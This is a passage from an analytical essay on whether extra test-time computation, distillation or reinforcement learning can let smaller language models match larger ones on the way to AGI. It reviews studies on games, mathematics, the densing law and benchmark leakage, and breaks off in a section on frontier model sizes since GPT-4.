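Inactive parameters in a mixture-of-experts model add almost nothing to training computation, so exchange rates based on training computation are weak evidence of how many total parameters an AGI needs.

### Games

The first clean measurements came from games, where it is easy to tell who won. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens and try to connect their own two sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself. Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations and runs the network at each node, so searching more nodes takes more test-time computation.

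On a 9×9 board, Jones varied the search from 1 to 512 nodes per move. Ten times more training computation made up for about a 15-fold cut in test-time computation, down to the limit of a single node. Conversely, ten times more search replaced about seven times more training. Each network's strength followed an S-curve as the search grew, so extra nodes eventually stopped helping.

Jones was surprised that training and search computation could replace each other so easily. Jones suggests this is because search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all positions. The networks differed in depth, width and length of training, so the measured exchange rate is between search and training computation, not between search and parameter count alone.

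Noam Brown gives a far larger figure for poker. Brown, now a researcher at OpenAI, built the poker program Libratus with Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University. According to VentureBeat, he said in a talk that letting Libratus compute for 20 seconds before a decision had the same effect as making the model 100,000 times larger.

Libratus's "model" was a strategy computed in advance, not a language model. Carnegie Mellon University explains that Libratus kept this strategy manageable by treating similar hands as identical, such as a king-high flush and a queen-high flush. In the final rounds, it computed a more detailed strategy for the situation it was in. Brown and Sandholm (2017) found in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* that if the program repeated this step as a hand went on, a perfect opponent would win much less from it.

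The 100,000-fold reduction in size also required a large increase in test-time computation. According to Brown's slides for *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*, Libratus ran on 1,200 processor cores. If it used all of them for 20 seconds, a decision took 24,000 core-seconds, whereas looking up a stored move takes a small fraction of one. The search would then have multiplied test-time computation by well over 100,000, at least as large a factor as the reduction in size.

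Searching during play was still worthwhile. Brown's later program Pluribus also did it, and beat top professionals at six-player poker after training that cost less than $150. But a poker or Hex program has the exact rules and can simulate what happens next, which a language model can rarely do outside mathematics and code.

### Problems with checkable answers

In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) collected results for several techniques and estimated how far each could trade training computation against test-time computation. They counted a trade only while the marginal rate was better than 6 to 1. The table converts their estimates from orders of magnitude into factors.

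| Technique | Source of the data | Range in training computation | Range in test-time computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more text | Chinchilla formula | 16× | 5× |
| Pruning (removing the least important parameters) | Image recognition | about 10× | about 10× |
| Tree search | Hex | 40× | 40× |
| Repeated attempts, ten submissions | Programming | 10× | 28× |
| Repeated attempts, unlimited checking | Programming | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |

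With the first two techniques, a developer uses more compute in training to get a smaller model that takes less compute to run. Search and repeated attempts let a developer use less compute in training and more at test time. Villalobos and Atkinson could not give a range for chain of thought because there was little data on it in 2023, more than a year before the first reasoning models.

The last two rows both use results from AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming system. With unlimited checking, the system succeeds if any of its programs passes. With ten submissions, it has to choose which ten programs to submit and may miss the one that works. That difference alone reduces the possible saving in training computation from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 10.

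From these results, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated what to expect from language models on different kinds of task. The parameter figures here assume that the training text shrinks in proportion to the model:

- On most language tasks that don't need specific facts, 10 to 100 times more test-time computation saves a factor of 10 in training, or about 3 in parameters.
- On tasks that involve sequential reasoning or split into easier parts, 100 to 1,000 times more saves a factor of 100 in training, or 10 in parameters.
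- On tasks with a cheap check and room for many attempts, 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more saves a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in training, or about 30 to 100 in parameters.

They had little confidence in the last estimate, which extrapolates over twice the range of the data. In a separate set of mathematics results, performance levelled off even with unlimited checking. They also expected that combining techniques would usually save less than the sum of the individual savings, because many of the techniques work in the same way.

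In the AlphaCode results with unlimited checking, a test already existed that could recognise the right answer. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, studied the harder case in which the system has to choose an answer without such a test. They gave mathematics problems to a version of Google's PaLM 2 and sorted the problems into five levels by how hard the model found them. They tried two ways of using extra computation. In one, a trained verifier scored each step and guided a search. In the other, a version of the model trained to revise its own answers did so. By choosing the best approach for each level, they could match the results of picking the best of many attempts while using about a quarter of the computation.

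They compared this with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters and the same amount of training text. The larger model therefore took 14 times as much computation to train and 14 times as much to produce each token. To make the totals equal, the researchers let the smaller model use all of the saving at test time. For a model M times smaller, this multiplies its test-time computation by:

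M + 3(M − 1) × (training tokens / tokens generated in use)

The 3 appears because training on a token takes three times as much computation as generating one. The fewer tokens a developer will generate, the more of the computation saved in training each one can use. Snell and colleagues considered three cases, with 0.16, 0.79 and 22 tokens generated for every training token. With M = 14, the smaller model can use about 260, 63 and 16 times its normal computation, respectively.

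With the larger allowances, the smaller model generally did better on the three easier levels and sometimes on the fourth. The larger model usually did better on the hardest problems, and it also did better when the allowance was only 16 times. No method made much progress on the fifth level. In the best case, up to 260 times more test-time computation replaced 14 times more parameters on problems the smaller model could already solve some of the time.

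The larger model answered each question once, without search. It would presumably have improved with search too, so the experiment does not show that a small model can match a larger one when both compute for longer.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, a 2025 study, reports a much larger gap. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters used test-time search to beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME contest. The study also found that small models could beat large ones while using less computation on the answers. On those problems the exchange was better than one for one, well beyond what Villalobos and Atkinson expected. But these are competition problems with short final answers, and the larger models again answered with a single chain of thought, so the factor of 135 is closer to a best case than a typical rate.

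### Choosing the size with test-time computation in mind

Those studies mostly start from models that developers had trained without planning for repeated attempts. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, asked what size to train in the first place if the model will get many attempts. Their "Train-to-Test" scaling law adds a term to the Chinchilla formula:

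L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here k is the number of attempts, and L is based on the probability that at least one of them is right. The developer has a fixed compute budget of 6ND for training and another of 2Nk for each token position in the answer. A model with fewer parameters (N) can therefore train on more tokens (D) and make more attempts within the same budgets.

The researchers fitted the law to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters and tested them on eight simple tasks. They found that the best model was much smaller than one sized by the Chinchilla rule, and trained on much more text. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the best small model scored 49.9% with 37 million parameters, while the best model from the standard Chinchilla range scored 27.3% with 455 million.

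Both models had the same training budget of 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP. By the 6ND rule, the smaller model trained on about 115 billion tokens, over 3,000 per parameter, and the larger one on about 9 billion. The test-time budget allowed the smaller model 27 attempts and the larger one 2. Together, the extra text and attempts made up for the smaller model having one-twelfth as many parameters, but they saved no training computation.

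The same thing happened on all eight tasks, and it persisted after further training on three of them, although the best models were then slightly less extreme. But the scores count a success if any attempt is right, so they assume a perfect verifier. This matters most for the knowledge test, because a verifier for facts must already have access to them. On that test, a model with 84 million parameters scored 14.6%, while one with 901 million scored 5.8%. Both models are also thousands of times smaller than the ones in dispute, and both scored below 0.2% on one of the science tests.

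The budget of 2Nk leaves out attention, a serious omission for long chains. To write each new token, a model must read the numbers it has saved for all the earlier ones, and moving them out of memory can take longer than the arithmetic. In *Kinetics*, Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) included this memory traffic in the budget and re-examined the Qwen3 models, which range from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters.

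Small models lose much of their advantage when memory traffic is counted as well as FLOPs. A Qwen3 model with twice the parameters stores only about 1.18 times as much data per token, so smaller models store more data relative to their size. The 0.6-billion-parameter model takes up 1.2 GB, but it needs 3.5 GB to store the data for 32,000 tokens of text. Counting only FLOPs, the 4-billion-parameter model could write about 24,000 tokens with the computation the 14-billion-parameter model uses to write 8,000. With memory traffic included, it could write only about 9,000. On difficult mathematics problems, 8,000 tokens is usually too few for the larger model, while 24,000 would be enough for the smaller one on most of them.

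On the AIME problems, Sadhukhan and colleagues found that extra compute was better used on a larger model up to about 14 billion parameters, and beyond that on longer chains of reasoning or more attempts. For another family of models, the threshold was 7 billion. These results count against the idea that a core of 1 billion parameters can make up for its size by reasoning at great length. They also don't support a requirement of trillions of parameters, since both thresholds were far lower. The threshold may be higher for harder work, but the study included no model above 32 billion parameters.

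The result also depends on how the model handles attention. The smaller models became competitive again when each new token could attend to only the most relevant earlier ones. The calculation is also specific to a data centre that serves many requests at once. On a single user's machine, reading the parameters can be the main bottleneck, which favours small models.

### An exchange rate and what it implies

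Most of these studies predate the widespread use of reasoning models or use small ones. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) covers a broad range of released models. Ruiloba Portilla did the study during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. He wanted to know whether developers could get around such a ban by using longer test-time computation.

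He grouped models by training computation and by the number of tokens they wrote, and averaged the ten best scores in each group. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, the test of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens. Models trained with about ten times more needed 111,300. (The test has 198 questions, so if these are totals for one run, they come to about 8,000 and 560 tokens per question.)

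Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. That is close to the factor of 15 that Jones found in Hex, though the agreement may be partly luck. The groups contain models from different developers and dates, and better training data or methods could account for some of the difference.

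The ratio of tokens also overstates the ratio of computation. If the models with less training have 3.2 times fewer active parameters, each of their tokens takes 3.2 times less computation, leaving out attention. Generating 14.4 times as many tokens then takes about 4.5 times as many FLOP.

A simple rule summarises the earlier estimates. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord took Jones's and Villalobos and Atkinson's results to mean that ten times more test-time computation is often worth 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude of pretraining. He suggested a value of 0.7:

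effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of test-time computation

For example, suppose a developer trains a dense model with 10^24 FLOP and then gives it 10,000 times its normal test-time computation.

1. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model has about 91 billion parameters.
2. The extra computation is 4 orders of magnitude, and 4 × 0.7 = 2.8.
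3. The model should therefore perform like one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP, about 630 times more. (Ord rounds this to 10^27.)
4. The best size grows with the square root of training computation, and √630 is about 25. The equivalent model has about 2.3 trillion parameters.

By this calculation, a model of moderate size could match one with trillions of parameters, but the result depends heavily on the rate. At a rate of 0.5, the same 10,000-fold increase makes the model equivalent to one with only 910 billion parameters, and at a rate of 1 it makes the model equivalent to one with 9.1 trillion.

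The rule can also be used in reverse to find how much extra computation would make up for a smaller model. One column assumes the larger model would have trained on the same text, and the other assumes it would have trained on proportionally more.

| Cut in parameters | Extra test-time computation, same text | Extra test-time computation, text in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2.7× | 7× |
| 10× | 27× | 720× |
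| 100× | 720× | 520,000× |

People who argue that longer computation can easily replace size often have something like the first column in mind, while their opponents are thinking of something like the second. Snell and colleagues' comparison belongs in the first column because it used two models trained on the same amount of text. The second column is the better guide when a developer would spend a larger budget on more text as well as more parameters.

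### Where the exchange breaks down

How much size extra computation replaces depends on the problem. Extra computation most clearly fails to make up for size on problems that the smaller model almost never solves, such as those at the fifth difficulty level in Snell and colleagues' experiment, where more attempts would hardly help.

Larger models also seem to gain more from extra computation on harder tests. Ruiloba Portilla compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at three levels of reasoning effort. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much per additional token. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in customer-service tasks, the smaller one gained more. He suggests that longer reasoning helps the smaller model mainly on easier tasks.

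It is hard to tell how much of this comes from size. The larger model has 5.6 times as many total parameters but only 1.4 times as many active ones, and it took 9 times as much computation to train. The 6ND rule implies that it also trained on about six times as much text.

Ruiloba Portilla also cites research by Huang and colleagues, which found that models below a critical size could not learn rare, complex tasks even with unlimited data, because common tasks used up their capacity. If that holds for large models, a model would have no chance of solving some problems until it had more parameters.

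Extra computation also helps less on tasks without a reliable verifier. *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026) gives the example of Minerva, a Google model for mathematics. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised Minerva's score on a set of competition problems from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the improvement stopped before 100 attempts. With a perfect way to check answers, the score could have kept rising for longer.

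A trained verifier can pick answers better than a vote, but a long search tends to find wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. For this reason, beam search did worse as its budget grew on the easier problems in Snell and colleagues' study. Some of the high-scoring solutions ended in repetitive, uninformative steps, and others were only one or two steps long. Similarly, when the model revised its answers without a way to choose among the versions, it turned about 38% of the correct ones back into wrong ones.

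For work that is hard to check, such as judging whether a novel is good, Villalobos and Atkinson's factor of 10 in training computation (3 in parameters) seems more reasonable to expect than their factor of 1,000 or more.

Longer reasoning may also do little to correct mistakes in perception, because a model converts an image into numbers before it starts to reason. If the conversion loses a small detail, such as which of two lines passes in front, a longer chain of thought cannot recover it. A tool that enlarges part of the image might help, since it would give the model new information. More parameters might help too, but better training on images could be what matters, so these errors alone are not evidence for the size hypothesis.

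### From measured rates to AGI

The measured rates are most informative about small steps. Villalobos and Atkinson note that GPT-4 took roughly 100 times as much training computation as GPT-3. On suitable tasks, a developer can therefore use extra test-time computation to preview the next generation of models. If today's best models are within one such step of AGI, and what they lack is mostly reasoning, they might reach it by computing longer at their present size.

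The strong test-time claim requires a much bigger step. Suppose an AGI that reasons briefly would need 10 trillion dense parameters, and the goal is to match it with 100 billion. At 20 tokens per parameter, the gap in training computation is four orders of magnitude. By Ord's rule, closing it would take 520,000 times more test-time computation. The rates at the ends of his range, 1 and 0.5, give 10,000 times and 100 million times. If a normal answer had 1,000 tokens, the smaller model would have to write anywhere from 10 million to 100 billion. A range that wide gives little indication of whether the approach is practical.

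It also assumes that the rate stays constant, which none of the data shows over so wide a range. Among the 2023 estimates, only the range for tasks whose answers are easy to check comes close, and it was an extrapolation. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, returns to extra tokens diminished in every period, and scores eventually levelled off. The rule calls for 520,000 times more computation, so it fails if a model levels off after 1,000 times more.

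But Ruiloba Portilla found that newer models could generally use more tokens before they stopped improving, although their gain per token showed no consistent trend. Brown's slides describe OpenAI's o1 as working for seconds, o3 for minutes and a later model that won a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours. Systems built around current models work for days or weeks. A week is about 60,000 times as long as ten seconds. These are different models with different training, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of longer computation at a fixed model size, but it does show that a limit measured on an older model should not be treated as permanent.

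A more serious problem is that the rates are usually averages over a benchmark, or come from a kind of problem chosen because extra computation was likely to help. If a small model could make up a factor of 100 in parameters by computing longer when proving theorems, but only a factor of 3 when judging business plans, the factor of 3 would limit how small an AGI could be. To estimate the smallest possible AGI, researchers would need rates for the tasks on which extra computation helps least, which they have measured least, partly because the results are so hard to score.

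The measurements are easier to apply to the first AGI. Larger models can also compute for longer, and gpt-oss-120b scored higher than gpt-oss-20b at every token budget Ruiloba Portilla compared. A developer trying to reach AGI as soon as possible will therefore probably use as large a model and as much test-time computation as it can afford.

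## How small models acquire abilities first seen in large ones

Once a large model reaches some level of ability, smaller models tend to reach it later. Mistral 7B came out in September 2023, and about four months later MiniCPM-1 roughly matched it with 2.4 billion parameters, about a third as many. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai et al., 2024) estimates how quickly the model size needed for a given benchmark score falls.

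### The densing law

Xiao and colleagues define a model's density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. If a model with 8 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 24 billion, its density is 3.

They did not train reference models that large. They estimated the effective sizes in four steps:

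1. They trained small reference models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, and fitted a formula like Chinchilla's to predict the loss on benchmark answers from parameters and training tokens.
2. Most models this small do no better than guessing on the benchmarks, so they used larger models to fit an S-shaped curve from loss to score.
3. For each model they wanted to rate, they worked backwards from its score to a loss, and from the loss to the size of a reference model with 1 trillion training tokens.
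4. They plotted the densities of 29 open base models against release date and fitted a line to the logarithm of the highest ones.

The scores came from five benchmarks: MMLU, the BBH reasoning tasks, the MATH competition problems, and the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP. Llama-1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. By the second half of 2024, the densest models had reached about 3. The highest density had doubled about every 95 days. *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, gives the later published figure of a doubling every 3.5 months, based on 51 models released up to April 2025.

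Put the other way round, the parameters needed for a given score halve every 3.5 months. Starting from a model with 1 trillion parameters, the number needed after t months is 10^12 × 2^(−t/3.5):

| Months later | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| 12 | 93 billion |
| 24 | 8.6 billion |
| 36 | 800 million |
| 60 | 6.9 million |
| 140 | about 1 |

The projection reaches one billion parameters, the size of Karpathy's cognitive core, in just under three years. It would reach a single parameter in under twelve years, so the trend must stop before then. The trend seems never to have applied to obscure facts, since models of a given size don't store more of them than they used to.

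Training on more text explains only part of the trend. Llama-1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, while the reference model is always trained on 1 trillion. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, the extra text alone should raise the density of an 8-billion-parameter model from about 1.2 to 2.9. Even unlimited text would raise it only to about 7, because the size term in the loss would remain. The measured rise was more than thirtyfold, so most of it must have come from better text, better training methods or scores that overstate ability.

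The projection also starts outside the range where the evidence is good. The densest models in the study had 4 and 9 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest open models at the time, was not among the densest, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of fully training such a large model. They assume that models of different sizes would have the same density if developers built them the same way and trained them fully. That is plausible, but the data behind the law don't include any attempt to shrink a trillion-parameter model.

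The rate is also uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that published estimates of how fast AI becomes more efficient differ by an order of magnitude. Those estimates mostly concern computation, not parameters, but the parameter projection is just as sensitive to the assumed rate. If the number of parameters needed halved every 7 months, it would fall from a trillion to 93 billion in two years, instead of to 8.6 billion.

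### How leaked questions could inflate the trend

A model can score higher on a benchmark without becoming more capable if its training data contains the test questions or close copies of them. Xiao and colleagues warned that this could distort their density estimates. Partly for this reason, they left out models that were trained further after pretraining, but developers sometimes add such material to pretraining too.

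*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports direct evidence of leaks in newer base models. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing past its answer. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test word for word, with the reference answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, 9% of MBPP, 7% of MMLU and 2% of BBH, which are four of the densing law's five benchmarks. Marking every leaked problem wrong cut its HumanEval score from 100% to 4%. This correction is harsh, because the model could probably have solved many of those problems anyway. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced only 9% of HumanEval, so not every newer model has leaks on this scale.

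A constant amount of leakage would raise every density without changing the growth rate. To inflate the rate, leakage would have to grow over time or help small models more than large ones. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites evidence that leakage has grown, but also that larger models benefit more from it because they can memorise more, which would lower the growth rate.

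The data covers 26 months, or about 7.4 doublings. If leaks made the newest models look four times denser than they were and did nothing for the oldest, two of those doublings would be false, and the true doubling time would be 4.8 months instead of 3.5. So leaks could make the law considerably too optimistic, but it would take an enormous amount of leakage to explain the whole trend. Measuring density on text published after the models' training would be a better test. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) already compares base models by how well they compress such text.

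### Distillation

The densing law describes how fast models shrink without explaining how developers manage it. One method is distillation, in which a large model serves as the teacher and a smaller one as the student. For reasoning, it usually works like this:

1. The teacher writes out solutions to a large number of problems, including its chain of thought.
2. The developer discards the bad solutions, for example those with a wrong final answer.
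3. The student trains on the remaining solutions by predicting each next token, just as in pretraining.
4. Given a new problem, the student writes the same kind of reasoning.

Training on a larger model's solutions gives the student much more guidance than trying problems itself. A 5,000-token solution gives it 5,000 predictions to correct. If it attempted the problem and learned only whether its answer was right, it would get one number for the whole attempt, with no indication of which steps were good.

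The best-known example is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company built its reasoning model R1 on DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion total parameters, and then distilled R1 into several much smaller student models. *AraReasoner* (2025), an evaluation of reasoning models in Arabic, lists students with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. DeepSeek found that its students reasoned better than the ordinary instruction-following versions of the models they started from. The 32-billion-parameter student, with about a twentieth of R1's total parameters, reportedly beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several standard benchmarks.

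A distilled model doesn't always have more ability per parameter than its teacher. Xiao and colleagues compared several small models with the larger ones from which developers had pruned or distilled them. Only Gemma 2 9B had more ability per parameter than the larger model. The others had less, perhaps because they got too little training afterward. These were base models tested on general benchmarks, so the result doesn't conflict with the success of R1's students at reasoning. But it suggests that a student can learn a teacher's way of solving problems more easily than the teacher's other abilities.

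### Reinforcement learning, step by step

R1 itself had no larger reasoning model to copy. DeepSeek first tested how far reinforcement learning alone could go, in a version called R1-Zero that started directly from the base model. Each training step worked as follows:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, reasoning before each answer.
2. A program gave each answer a reward for a correct result and another for using the required format.
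3. For each answer, the program subtracted the average reward of the 16 answers to that question and divided by their standard deviation.
4. Training made the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely, within limits on how far one step could change the model.

Suppose all 16 answers use the required format and 4 of them are right. Each right answer then scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from that question.

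Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME contest from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps and about 5.3 million answers, without changing its number of parameters. Its answers became much longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives without being shown how. The training taught the model to use test-time computation, which base models use poorly.

The same method has done much less for small base models, at least in shorter training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used it on two Qwen3 models in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. On the 2024 AIME problems, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 20% to 27%, and the 4-billion-parameter model from about 12% to 23%. DeepSeek's far larger base model started from a similar score and reached 78%. Size might explain some of this difference, but DeepSeek also trained for many more steps and eventually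 let its model write up to 65,536 tokens, while Zhang and colleagues capped theirs at 8,192.

A fairer comparison of distillation and reinforcement learning uses the same base model for both. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one distilled from R1 and one trained by reinforcement learning. The distilled version solved clearly more problems than the base model regardless of the number of attempts, while the version trained by reinforcement learning beat the base model only when attempts were few.

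By 2026, the small model VibeThinker-3B rivaled Claude Opus 4.5 on hard mathematics and programming problems. It is the best evidence so far that a small network can do this kind of reasoning.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Yue and colleagues started a dispute about what reinforcement learning does by comparing models trained with it to their base models. They tested models with up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems with images, and counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was right. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

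Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, and that the model loses some of the rarer ones. In one training run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain how base models, which haven't had this training, solve problems when given many attempts. The researchers read a base model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one valid solution to 24 of them.

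Later work on small models also suggests that reinforcement learning draws on abilities the base model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Zhang and colleagues let a 4-billion-parameter base model write its own solutions, but substituted the token chosen by the version with reinforcement learning wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement on AIME problems. Just making the base model begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35%.

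The opposing evidence comes mostly from controlled tasks. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, cites experiments by Yuan and colleagues in which reinforcement learning taught models to combine two operations they already knew separately. The models then used this skill in new settings. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were undetectable early in reinforcement learning and clearly present at the end. New features are weaker evidence than new solutions because a model might use them to reach answers it could already reach.

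Qu argues that both sides can be right, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do. Qu trained three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters to perform two operations on five-digit strings. One moved the first digit to the end, and the other added 3 to the first digit. The models did each operation almost perfectly but never solved a test problem that mixed the two, even in 64 attempts. After reinforcement learning, two of the models still solved none, while the third, Gemma 3 1B, solved 48%. According to the training logs, Gemma had solved a mixed problem on 6 of 2,000 practice questions before reinforcement learning, so it had some correct answers to reinforce.

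Qu then gave the models 100 worked examples of mixed problems before reinforcement learning. One of the two that had failed, Qwen3-1.7B, now solved 6% of the problems on a single attempt, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45%. The share it solved within 64 attempts also rose, from 18% to 48%. So reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve problems that it could not solve before in any practical number of attempts, but it needs a few successes to start from.

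*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured how many successes a model needs in training to learn a new behavior. The models, with 1.3 million to 85 million parameters, played a text game in which they sometimes had to give up on a familiar tool and try another. They trained on groups of attempts at the same problem, and a group helped them learn to switch only if at least one attempt made the switch and won. When about 35 such groups were expected over a whole run, half of the runs learned to switch, compared with one in ten when 10 were expected and nine in ten when 80 were. When the switch was too rare for any run to learn with the normal amount of training, models could learn it with four to eight times as much.

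### What this means for a small base model

If reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable, a small model can never do more than its base model could do with enough attempts. Greater reliability would still be very useful. Raising the success rate per attempt from 1% to 50% cuts the attempts needed for a 99% chance of a right answer from 459 to 7. Because the verifier is used during training, the trained model can often answer correctly on tasks where no verifier is available. There also seems to be a lot of room for improvement. Yue and colleagues found that even after reinforcement learning, the share of problems models solved in one attempt was over 40 percentage points lower than the share their base models solved within 256 attempts.

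If reinforcement learning can also build new abilities from rare successes, the base model's size matters mainly through how rare those successes are. Take DeepSeek's groups of 16 answers and suppose, very roughly, that the threshold of 35 successful groups also holds for large models:

- A base model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts needs about 22,000 groups, or 700 training steps.
- One that succeeds once in a million needs about 2.2 million groups, or 68,000 steps. That is more than six times as long as R1-Zero's training.

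The threshold comes from tiny models in a simple game, and it varied with the training settings. A real training run also includes easier problems, which can teach skills that give the model a better chance at the hard ones. But the calculation shows how a larger base model could learn something by reinforcement learning that a smaller one, with the same training, would not. It also shows how a teacher can help. In Qu's experiment, 100 examples were enough to make a model that had learned nothing improve quickly.

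Yue and colleagues tested fairly short training runs on models no larger than 32 billion parameters, and left open whether much more training would take a model beyond what its base model can do. For a small AGI, the more important gap is that nearly all the evidence on both sides comes from problems whose answers can be checked automatically, which would not be true of much of an AGI's work.

### Very small networks on puzzles

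Some networks thousands of times smaller than these language models do well on abstract puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has 27 million parameters and the Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million. Both apply the same layers repeatedly to refine an answer. Their developers tested them on ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle in it shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

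*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) cites a score of 45% for the Tiny Recursive Model on that benchmark. In mid-2025, ARC Prize measured 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 35.7% for Claude Opus 4. R1 has almost 100,000 times as many parameters as the Tiny Recursive Model. The comparison is rough because ARC Prize tests on puzzles that are not public.

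At first sight this is striking support for small models that compute longer. But Moghe and Chin also describe an analysis by Roye-Azar and colleagues of where the score came from:

- About 10 of the 45 points depended on running the network on 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and combining the results.
- The network used a learned label for each puzzle. Without the labels, its accuracy fell to zero.
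- A single step of refinement gave about 94% of the final accuracy, so the repeated passes added little when the network was answering.

Computing for longer on each puzzle therefore contributed little to the high score. The network had trained specifically on this kind of puzzle, and its reliance on labels suggests that it learned particular puzzles more than a general way of solving them. The language models had no such training and could also write software and answer questions about history.

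General models can also improve a great deal on these puzzles with more test-time computation. Moghe and Chin used DeepSeek V3.2 with its thinking mode off and without training it on the puzzles. The model solved 15.5% of a public set when asked once. They then built a system in which several copies of the model looked for patterns and another wrote a program to apply the rule. The system tested the program on the puzzle's example grids, which served as a verifier, and could go back to look for new patterns if the program failed. This raised the score to 67%, with two answers allowed per puzzle, at a cost of $0.62 per puzzle.

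A 7-million-parameter network that solves one family of puzzles is no more general than a chess program. Having one such network for each of 100,000 tasks would take 700 billion parameters, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3, and the system would still need a way to identify each task. An AGI also has to handle tasks that nobody trained it for, and many of them combine skills that this collection would hold in separate networks.

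### Teachers and the first AGI

Distillation is the strongest reason to think that a moderate-sized model could be an AGI, but it is weak evidence that the first AGI will be that size. A student model needs a teacher that already has the ability, so if the teacher can do everything an AGI must do, it was an AGI before the student was.

A small model can learn from programs or people instead of a larger model. Qu's 100 examples of mixed operations came from a program, and people have written solutions to an enormous number of problems. The student can also surpass its teacher through reinforcement learning on tasks where answers are easy to check. A small model could therefore become the first AGI if its developer collected enough good examples of every kind of work, but the developer could also train a larger model on those examples, which would probably reach AGI sooner.

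Small models might match the abilities of large ones after only a short delay. If the first AGI had 5 trillion parameters and the densing law applied to it, a version with 500 billion would follow within a year. Abilities that depend on stored facts would probably take longer, unless the smaller version could look the facts up.

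## Size, pretraining loss and capability in frontier models since GPT-4

The models released since GPT-4 show how developers trade size against longer computation when they have to pay for both. Between 2023 and 2025 the best models seem to have become much smaller and more capable, and in 2026 they seem to have grown again. Much of this is inferred, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish parameter counts for their leading models. But in November and December 2026 both companies published their pretraining losses, which give some idea of how much of the progress came from better base models.

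### How models shrank after GPT-4

Up to GPT-4, the best models kept getting larger. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, and GPT-3 had 175 billion two years later. GPT-4, released in March 2023, is usually estimated at 1.8 trillion, though OpenAI has never confirmed this. Using that figure, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI argued in December 2024 that the trend had since reversed. He estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

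His method relied on price and speed. A larger model generally takes longer to produce each token and costs more to run, so what a developer charges, and how fast the text arrives, are clues to size. These were the figures in late 2024:

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|
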